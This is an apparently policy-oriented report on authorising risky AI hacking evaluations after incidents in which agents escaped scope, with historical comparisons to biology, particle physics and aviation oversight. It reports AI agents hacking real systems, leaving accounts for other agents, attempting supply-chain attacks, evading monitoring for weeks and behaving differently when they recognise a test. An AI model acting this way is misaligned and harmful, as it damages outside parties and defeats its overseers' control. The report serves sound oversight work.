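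An outside reviewer could have found the open connection by reading the test plan. But AISI says such settings were common practice, so a reviewer from the same field might have approved them in June. Approving them after 21 July would have been much harder to defend. The fault was a poor judgement that anyone could see, so AISI needed a reviewer with the authority to refuse more than it needed one with better technical tools.

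### The rate of out-of-scope actions

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about 0.16 per run. That average is misleading, because all 19 occurred in 10 runs. The share of runs that went out of scope is more useful:

10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8.2%

The rates differ greatly between models. AISI attributes 17 actions to Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions from small samples.

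| Model | Runs | Runs out of scope | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

These intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left messages and accounts online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. If this halved the number of independent runs, the interval for all seven models would widen to roughly 4% to 18%. The halving is only an illustration, since AISI has not published an estimate of how strongly the runs affected one another.

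In the invented case, a rate of 8.2% would mean that about 164 of the 2,000 runs went out of scope. A monitor that missed 1% of violations would then have about an 80% chance of missing at least one. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, of what the institute might face if the developer's promise to keep its agents offline proved false and the model behaved like AISI's average.

Anthropic's rate was much lower, at six runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%. But Anthropic's total included every run in which a model might have got online, probably including many without a working connection, while AISI gave all its agents internet access. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI included failed attempts. An applicant who quotes the lower figure as a general measure of risk should have to say how many of the runs could realistically have gone wrong.

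### Testing the same behaviour in simulation

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, in a full simulation. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No real project or person received the harmful code.

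The simulated test shows that an evaluator can study this behaviour without exposing strangers to it. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol falls within the wide interval from AISI's live runs, so there is no sign that simulation produced a very different result. The comparison can't establish much more, because the live test had only one bad run of that model and the two tests used different tasks.

Simulated tests are less realistic than live ones. A model that recognises a simulation may do things it would not do to a real person, as Mythos 5 did when it mistook the real internet for a fake one. The 29.2% figure could therefore overstate how often Astra would attack a real project, or understate it if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. An applicant who wants live internet access should explain why resolving this uncertainty is important enough to justify putting other people at risk.

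Even if the test is described as a simulation, the institute in the invented case would have to confirm that the simulated network wasn't connected to anything else. Anthropic's tests were also meant to take place in simulated networks, but the models found the open connection.

Good results from other tests don't remove the need for safeguards. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests of Astra found both scope violations and gaps in monitoring. Socket, the software security company that published the article, has an interest in the subject, but OpenAI gives a similar warning. In September it added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

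### Whether the state evaluator did better

AISI noticed its problem sooner than the two companies did, but it didn't make a safer decision beforehand.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular's environment | AISI |
| First contact or break-in outside | 8 July | April | 25 July |
| Discovery | 19 July | 23 July | 28 July |
| Time undetected | 11 days | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days |
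| How it came to light | Security alert, after the victim had gone public | Search of old transcripts | Alert about unusual network traffic |
| From discovery to public disclosure | 2 days | 7 days | 7 days |

AISI's advantage came partly from its circumstances. It had 122 runs to watch, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and Anthropic had more than 141,000 runs to search. OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier may also have made AISI's staff more alert. The agent that set off the alarm had used an anonymity network, which stands out, and an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

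AISI's control of its own test systems let its staff end the runs quickly but did not prevent the incident. AISI also took the most obvious risk of the three by giving its agents internet access. It had no product to sell and could have waited for a safer design.

In all three cases in the table, the people who wanted to run the test also approved it. That arrangement failed in a government institute as well as in private companies, but one incident at each organisation can't settle whether governments test more safely than companies. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second outside testing organisation disclosed incidents on 4 August, the same day as AISI.

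Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and AISI had no model to advertise. These facts are hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, which some commentators suspected, according to Pinsent Masons.

### Pauses and the terms for resuming

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and shut down the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused some training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. It restarted that run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*.

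For evaluations, OpenAI made resumption depend on the individual workload. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber tests to start again. The new terms include:

- tighter isolation, with separate network controls that should hold even if one of them fails
- monitoring of the model's written reasoning in every evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
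- a pause after the most severe alerts, unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false
- clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve its restart.

These terms address the July failures quite closely. In June, on-call staff had an alert but let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have to pause the run unless they could quickly explain a severe alert. OpenAI still decides whether it has met its own terms. The reviewers it names are a group of its own safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an outside authorising body would learn about most of the improvements only from the company.

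Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry, also mentions stronger security procedures and organisational changes.

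In July, Anthropic promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check its contractors more rigorously, but it did not set out a test that a contractor would have to pass before evaluations resumed. The promise to check contractors matters more to an authorising body, because the original fault arose from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor that neither noticed. The body could ask for the results of those checks, including any failures.

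AISI is building monitors that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. It will also require a specific justification for internet access and check that tasks have a solution within the permitted scope. These changes partly extend the detailed network controls that AISI already used in its other evaluations but had left out of these tests. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. On 23 October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued its attack.

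The people affected have depended heavily on the testers' honesty. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only because Anthropic told them, so they could hardly have complained to a regulator or brought a claim before then. AISI notified GitHub and the users its agents had contacted, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. An authorising body can't assume that victims will notice a failed test themselves.

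Anthropic and AISI both planned independent reviews by METR. Anthropic said its review would include all the transcripts and some access to the models, while AISI was still settling the scope when it disclosed its incident. METR wants investigators to have more access than it had at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it says they need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR has an interest in this proposal because it would probably carry out some of the investigations. But its staff had just spent six days on the largest of these incidents without being able to examine the training that preceded it or the company's response.

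## How hazardous biology was authorised

Biologists faced the same problem fifty years ago. The people best able to judge a dangerous experiment were usually the ones who wanted to do it, and officials had to decide how much to trust them. The United States has since tried several ways of approving such work, and the results are well documented.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join DNA from one organism to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. This recombinant DNA let researchers copy a chosen gene in bulk. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, people feared that genes from a pathogen could turn *E. coli* into a carrier of disease, perhaps even of cancer. Escaped bacteria might also multiply, so closing the laboratory would not contain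 them.

In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss the hazards. Berg had already postponed his own plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but researchers widely observed it. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA.

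About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They concluded that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead behind physical and biological barriers, as reported in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Researchers were to design containment into each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. This was hard to do because, according to the statement, the hazards were extremely difficult to evaluate.

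The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines banned five categories of experiment and assigned most others two containment levels, one for the laboratory (P) and one for the organism (EK, after the K-12 strain of *E. coli*).

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access and precautions against airborne droplets |
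| P3 | Controlled access, safety cabinets and air that flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain, which survives poorly in the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, in which at most one cell in 100 million can keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness independent tests in animals and other settings have confirmed |

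Researchers could sometimes use weaker physical containment if they used stronger biological containment. DNA from most adult primate tissue might carry hidden viruses able to infect people, so the guidelines called for either P4 physical containment with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain.

The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding and did not bind private companies. In 1978 the NIH extended them to all recombinant DNA experiments, including those it did not fund, at any institution that took its money for such research.

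### A safeguard inside the organism

An official in Washington could not see whether a laboratory in California kept its doors shut. Biological containment made this less important, because it relied on using a bacterium too weak to be likely to survive outside the laboratory.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, led the team that built χ1776, the best-known weakened strain. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall that the human body does not supply. Growing cells burst without the acid. The strain also needed a second nutrient and died in bile salts, so a single mutation would not have let it live in the gut. Researchers found it tiresome to grow because it was so delicate.

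Anyone with a sample could test the strain. The tester spreads a known number of cells on a plate without the nutrient and counts the colonies that grow. If none grow, the tester can be 95% confident that the survival rate is below about 3 divided by the number of cells, the same approximation used for staged halts. Showing that fewer than one cell in 100 million survives therefore takes about 300 million cells with no survivors. A dense culture holds roughly a billion cells per millilitre, so a third of a millilitre is enough. To bound an AI monitor's miss rate equally tightly, the institute in the invented case would have to stage about 300 million violations.

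The calculation makes the bacteria look a little safer than it should. Cells from one culture share ancestors and so aren't independent samples, which is why a careful tester would use many separate cultures. The bacteria may also survive differently in a sewer or an intestine than on a plate, so the EK3 level required tests in animals and other environments.

AI has no close equivalent. A model's trained refusals are also built in, but a safeguards-off test deliberately removes them. Unlike bacteria, a model may also behave better because it recognises a test, as OpenAI's o3 did to some extent.

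AI evaluations have partial equivalents. An agent that runs on the tester's computers depends on them much as χ1776 depended on its nutrient, so staff can stop it by ending the run, as AISI did. This doesn't work if the agent has copied the weights elsewhere, and it doesn't undo harm already done. Testers can also make the dangerous product useless outside the test, for example by having the model attack software that they wrote for the test and nobody else uses. An authorising body could check this fairly easily by looking at the target.

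### Local committees and the Cambridge review

The 1976 guidelines required each institution to set up a committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee, to review its own recombinant DNA work. Committee members are close enough to inspect the laboratory every week, which a distant agency cannot do, but most of them are the applicant's colleagues. Since 1978, at least two members have had to come from outside the institution.

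An early breach showed how much the system relied on researchers to know and follow the rules. In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The journal *Science* made the episode public that September. By then the NIH had also certified the original plasmid, so the breach probably endangered nobody, but the local committee had not prevented it.

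In a worse case in 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from bacteria in her laboratory, and the university did not report the infection to the federal programme for dangerous pathogens. A small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered it the next year by requesting the university's records. The university later paid a $1 million penalty.

The NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and strengthen the local committees. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), institutions currently register their committee and update its details every year. Under the draft, they would instead send a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH approval and last four years. They would also have to publish the committee's membership. Approving an assurance would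 still mean checking documents, so the institution would still carry out the daily checks.

When Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and asked for a pause on P3 and P4 work. The city then appointed a review board of residents with no expertise in the field. The board spent more than 100 hours on the question, much of it hearing scientists who disagreed with one another.

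In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. All P3 work had to use at least an EK2 strain. Institutions had to try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers' intestines, and a city committee would oversee the work. In February, after laboratories had lost about seven months, the council made the rules law for companies as well as universities and banned P4 work.

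The residents on Cambridge's board could not have designed a safe laboratory, but they could tell which safeguards depended on a scientist's good habits, and they required a strain that anyone could test. A government institute with few AI specialists could question an applicant's critics in the same way. This would be harder if the model was secret, because outside experts may know nothing about an unreleased model, whereas the board could hear from any biologist who had read the literature.

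From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages. Its scientists had meanwhile tested one of the original fears in a P4 laboratory. They put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Nobody has traced an illness in the population to the recombinant DNA work of those years. The mouse experiments suggest that much of the feared danger never existed, though the precautions may also have worked.

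The NIH could safely relax its rules because the hazard it had estimated in 1976 stayed roughly the same while it gathered evidence. AI models change much faster, so three months of good results with one model are weaker evidence about its successor. AISI found this when it applied a judgement about earlier models' restraint to a later model.

### The field test that a court stopped

One of the five bans in 1976 covered the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. In 1978 the NIH gave its director the power to make exceptions. The director suggested that the advisory committee might draw up clearer standards for using that power, but according to the D.C. Circuit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), they "never emerged".

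In September 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley asked to spray altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. The natural bacteria help frost form on leaves. The researchers had altered theirs not to do this, and hoped they would displace the natural ones and protect the crops. Members of the NIH's advisory committee worried about missing information and possible effects on rainfall. The committee voted seven to five, with two abstentions, to recommend approval, but the NIH director postponed his decision.

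The researchers cut the number of sites from six to one. In April 1983 the committee voted 19–0 in favour, and the director approved the test. The test would have been the first authorised release of engineered bacteria. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued, and a district court blocked it in May 1984, a week before it was due to begin. According to the court's opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, all parties agreed that the NIH had approved the test without an environmental assessment document.

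The government argued on appeal that the NIH had considered the substance and only the document was missing. The D.C. Circuit looked for that substance in the committee's minutes. The minutes contained one sentence on the most obvious danger, that the bacteria would spread. According to that sentence, insects or air might carry some away, but few living cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival. The sentence came almost word for word from the researchers' own proposal.

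The court called this a "complete failure" to consider what the bacteria might do if they spread. It also gave no weight to the director's finding of "no significant risk", because nothing beyond the committee's discussion supported it. The judges upheld the order blocking the test until the NIH had properly assessed the risk, though they did not rule that the test was dangerous. They also lifted a wider ban on approving other releases.

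The US Army made a similar mistake. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985) summarises a ruling from three months later that the Army's environmental assessment for a biological test facility in Utah was also "conclusory", meaning it stated a result without the reasoning behind it.

The parallel with AI tests is close. If the institute in the invented case copies "the environment is isolated and any escape would be brief" from the developer's application into its approval, it repeats an unchecked claim under its own name. An official can catch this before signing by comparing the approval with the application and asking what the institute added.

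The two cases differ in who could object. American environmental law required the NIH to examine the consequences of its decision, and the NIH had announced the proposal publicly. Nobody commented at the time, but the notice let opponents learn of the test and go to court before it happened. Developers usually give no such notice of a hacking test, so the people an escaped agent might reach can't object beforehand.

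The field test took place in April 1987, almost three years late, and monitoring found little spread. The delay held back an experiment that seems to have been harmless. A similar delay would make most AI tests pointless, because the model would be obsolete.

A company's plan for a similar test had meanwhile exposed a different weakness, which was that an agency could do a review good enough to survive in court without knowing where the applicant did its experiments. The Environmental Protection Agency gave Advanced Genetic Sciences a permit to spray frost-preventing bacteria on strawberries, and in early March 1986 a court upheld it, as ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records. Later that month the agency suspended the permit and fined the company after learning that it had already injected the bacteria into trees on the open roof of its building, in experiments that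 were supposed to take place in containment.

### Flu viruses that spread through the air

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that someone would copy the method.

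Both teams had NIH funding and approval for their laboratory work, and the national argument began only when they tried to publish. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the research, which they later extended to a year. The board reversed its position in March after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both papers in full that spring and summer.

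The viruses already existed by then, so the board could only affect who read about them. An authorising body that first sees an AI test when the developer asks to publish the results is in the same position, because the dangerous outputs are already stored and any agent that was going to escape has done so.

The United States adopted its first policy on such "dual-use" research in March 2012. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. That October, the government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped around 20 projects, though the NIH later let about half of them resume.

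In December 2017 a review framework replaced the pause. If research proposed for NIH funding was likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, the NIH was to refer the proposal to a panel in its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services. The panel would weigh risks, benefits, safety and possible alternatives, and could recommend attaching conditions to the funding or refusing it.

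By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. This may be because few experiments met the definition, and researchers may also have avoided those that did. But the panel saw only the projects the NIH chose to send, so we can't tell from the low number whether the NIH sent the right ones. The department also kept the panel's members and reasoning confidential, and the public learned from *Science* in 2019 that two flu projects had been approved.

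An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, shows the difficulty. EcoHealth used it to pay for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff decided that the work did not need the panel's review, but they required EcoHealth to stop and tell the NIH immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report. The NIH asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and never got them. The NIH also said that the viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

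The condition set a clear numerical limit, but the NIH depended on EcoHealth to notice a breach, and EcoHealth depended on a laboratory abroad. There was a similar chain of dependence between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular, and both companies were wrong about the internet connection. An authorising body that sets a numerical limit therefore has to decide who measures compliance and who holds the original records.

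### The order of May 2025 and the present rules

A stricter policy, issued in May 2024 and due to take effect on 6 May 2025, made researchers and their institutions responsible for more of the first assessment. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. According to a University of Maine notice, the NIH also gave grant holders a few weeks, until 30 June, to search their own projects for such work, so institutions again had to judge their own research.

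The U.S. government took 441 days to issue its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban covers work that would have any of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and could also seriously harm society. Research that only might have such an outcome can get funding after review. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

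| Stage | Who judges | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The lead researcher | Their own knowledge of the work |
| Before applying | An official at the institution, who certifies the application | Mainly the researcher's account |
| If the work might be dangerous | A review group at the institution, with at least five members and no conflicts of interest | An analysis it writes with the researcher |
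| Before funding | A federal review body, which advises the funding agency | The same group's full assessment and safety plan |
| During the work | The institution's review group, at least once a year | Whether the researcher follows the plan |

The federal body improves on a system in which the NIH decided what to refer. Funding agencies must check researchers' declarations on proposals they are considering and look for dangerous work that researchers missed. Each year, the federal body may also audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. If it picks them at random, a single false declaration has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited. If there are ten, the chance of auditing at least one is at most about 94% (1 − 0.75^10). Random audits, like random samples of transcripts, are better at finding a common problem than a single case.

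Researchers who discover that their work may have become dangerous must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. The penalties are heavier than before. An institution can lose its current grants and up to five years of future federal life-science funding. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), a false certification may also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

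The policy generally exempts purely computational research, and stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. If a private developer paid for a text-only test of a chatbot's knowledge of viruses, the test would therefore normally fall outside the policy both because it is computational and because it is privately funded. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House plans a group to monitor AI in biology, but a monitoring group doesn't approve tests.

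Microbiologists object to the policy's breadth. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the professional society ASM warns that it could hinder the response to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some people who want tighter rules are also unhappy, because they fear that vague wording will confuse researchers. A project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which two committees could interpret differently. An authorising body for AI tests would have the same trouble with a phrase like "significant risk of escape" unless it gave examples or a numerical threshold.

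The system was still incomplete in the autumn. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Guidance from the funding agencies was due by 17 November, and a summary published that day by the law firm Jones Day (2026) mentions only the July policy.

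### Whether scientists should judge their own work

The 1974 pause is the best argument for self-governance. Scientists raised the alarm about their own research before any known accident, and gave up promising experiments though no law required it. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so the NIH could relax its guidelines as the evidence improved. That would have been slower if legislation had fixed every containment level.

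Researchers also know details that an outsider may take months to learn. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training rather than risk banning useful research. ASM represents the people whose work a ban would affect, but the harms it describes are real. An official who refuses every test they can't fully inspect will also lose useful knowledge.

The first objection to Asilomar is that most of the people there worked in the field or close to it. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The meeting dealt well with its chosen question of how to do the experiments safely. But scientists were less suited to decide whether the public should accept the remaining risk, and Cambridge's residents had reason to want a say in that decision.

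Outsiders exposed the later failures. A journal revealed the San Francisco breach, a campaign group found the infection in Texas, and it took a lawsuit to show that the NIH had copied its applicants. These examples are biased, because a problem that a local committee quietly fixes rarely becomes news, but they still suggest that local review needs someone outside the institution who can get the records.

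Self-governance in biology was also backed by control over funding. Universities need NIH grants, so the NIH could impose rules on them without a new law. The large AI developers pay for their own tests, so a government institute has no grant to withhold from them. Unless a statute requires the institute's approval, a developer that dislikes its conditions can usually run the test anyway.

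## How particle physics, aviation and drug trials were authorised

The NIH could withhold grants and consult its own scientists. Approvers in some other fields have relied more heavily on the applicant. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reviewed the safety of its own collider. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. Britain's medicines regulator allowed a drug's first trial in humans based on the drug company's data. The collider has done no known harm to anyone outside CERN, but two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and the drug nearly killed six volunteers.

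### The collider and its reviewers

The Large Hadron Collider collides beams of protons in a 27-kilometre ring. Before it started up in 2008, a few scientists feared that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would stay inside Earth and slowly swallow it. No outside regulator had authority over this risk, so CERN, which runs the collider, was in effect both the applicant and the authorising body. CERN answers to a council of its member states and has immunity from lawsuits in its host countries, Switzerland and France.

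The American law professor Eric Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* how physicists several times changed their reasons for believing that colliders were safe. In 1999, during a similar scare over an American collider, they said that no machine in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams calculated that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make one if space has hidden extra dimensions.

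CERN then asked for a safety report. The result was *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). One of its six authors worked at CERN, but CERN called the whole group independent in *The safety of the LHC*. The group argued that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that most physicists expect but nobody has observed directly. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned it.

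CERN's managers commissioned a second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and an earlier version listed the fifth there too. The review drew on a long technical paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Mangano was one of the five reviewers, and Giddings had already secured a visiting post at CERN.

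In the second review, Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate, but they added a separate argument in case they did not. Johnson's claim that the review dropped the evaporation argument therefore overstates the change.

### An argument that outsiders could check

The added argument concerns cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit Earth. Some of them collide with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues took the measured rate of such arrivals and multiplied it by Earth's surface area and age:

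5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

CERN expected each of the two main detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. Anyone can repeat this calculation, and the cosmic-ray arrival rates come from several experiments that had nothing to do with the collider's safety.

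The calculation leaves a gap, however. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to remain inside Earth. Giddings and Mangano looked for stars dense enough to stop the fast ones, and found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. These stars still exist, so either such black holes do not form or they do no harm.

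This part of the argument was much harder to check. Ellis thought that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow the Giddings and Mangano paper. CERN also released the paper only after its own scientific committee endorsed it.

At least one outsider managed a serious reply. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist employed by the German government, posted two objections in August 2008 and suggested raising the collider's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano answered one within 19 days. According to Johnson, CERN had not answered the other, about very small black holes, by late 2009. Publication let later readers see which objection remained open, although it did not guarantee Plaga an answer.

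CERN's claims also grew stronger as they moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger". The president of CERN's council then asked a panel of the laboratory's own advisers for an independent opinion. In the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the panel said the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger.

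The same thing could easily happen in the invented case. An engineer might write that she tried 40 routes out of the test environment and found none open. Her manager might then write that the environment is isolated, and the developer might describe escape as impossible in its application. The institute should therefore ask for the engineer's note.

CERN's experts did miss simpler problems. In 2007 a magnet unit burst during a test because its designers at Fermilab, an American partner laboratory, had overlooked a basic balance of forces. The mistake was not caught in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. The next year a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units shortly after the collider started. Neither accident was related to black holes, but they are a reason to give less weight to the number of reviews an applicant can list.

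### The lawsuit in Hawaii

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the collider until the government had assessed its environmental effects. They relied on the same environmental law that had halted the field test of frost-preventing bacteria.

The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) without ruling on the physics. Judge Helen Gillmor held that the American contribution was too small a part of the project to bring it under the Act. She accepted that scientists disagreed, and wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists". Unlike the bacteria test, the LHC had no approval from an American agency.

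The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in August 2010 for a different reason. It held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner had no standing, or right to bring the case. Standing requires a credible threat of harm, and according to the passage reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), Wagner had shown only a speculative fear.

Someone who feared an AI hacking test would probably have the same difficulty in an American court. Nobody can predict whose server an escaped agent would reach, so hardly anyone could show a credible threat to themselves. A court is therefore unlikely to review the danger before the test, which makes the authorising body's decision more important.

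### How to judge experts without being one

Johnson asked what a judge should do if such a case reached the merits. An urgent hearing can take place within about ten days, and no judge could learn particle physics in that time. Expert witnesses would help less than usual, because about half the world's particle physicists did research at CERN and many of the others knew those who did.

Weighing costs against benefits doesn't help either. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner calculated that the earlier American collider was a waste of money once he counted the risk to humanity. Johnson redid the calculation with figures he considered equally reasonable and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Depending on how he valued human lives, the cost of extinction ranged from nothing to several septillion dollars.

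He proposed that courts examine the people and the way they worked, under four headings:

- Defective theory: how new the underlying science is, and whether earlier assurances in the same field have lasted.
- Faulty work: how likely it is that the analysts miscalculated, used bad data or made a wrong assumption.
- Credulity and neglect: whether the organisation's culture discourages doubt, as investigators found at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.
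- Bias and influence: who employs the reviewers, and what they would lose by finding a danger.

CERN did badly on Johnson's preliminary assessment, especially under the last heading. He wrote that a drug company would cause a scandal if it relied on a safety panel made up of five of its own employees. In Johnson (2017), *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, he added that Ellis, one of the reviewers, had since called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", which is an awkward phrase to use about his own review. Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter, and he accepted that people were entitled to have CERN demonstrate it.

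Experts may also accept more risk than the public would. According to Johnson, four physicists who assessed the American collider regarded a one-in-5,000 risk of destroying Earth as "comfortable". With six billion people alive, that risk equals 1.2 million expected deaths. An authorising body can avoid arguing about such a figure by deciding what risk it will accept before it reads the applicant's estimate.

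One objection to Johnson's method is that biased people can be right. He thought a disaster very unlikely and did not want the collider closed. A court that applied his headings strictly might stop any project whose builders were the only experts. The headings are more useful for deciding what to investigate further. For example, if an applicant does badly on bias, the institute could pay a second team to argue that the test is dangerous, an idea Johnson takes from the physicist Francesco Calogero.

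### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to make some of the checks on its behalf. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. These figures are only a guide, but nobody disputes that the gap is large. The Boeing employees who act for the FAA work in a separate unit, though Boeing still pays them. The FAA decides which tasks to hand over and audits the unit's work.

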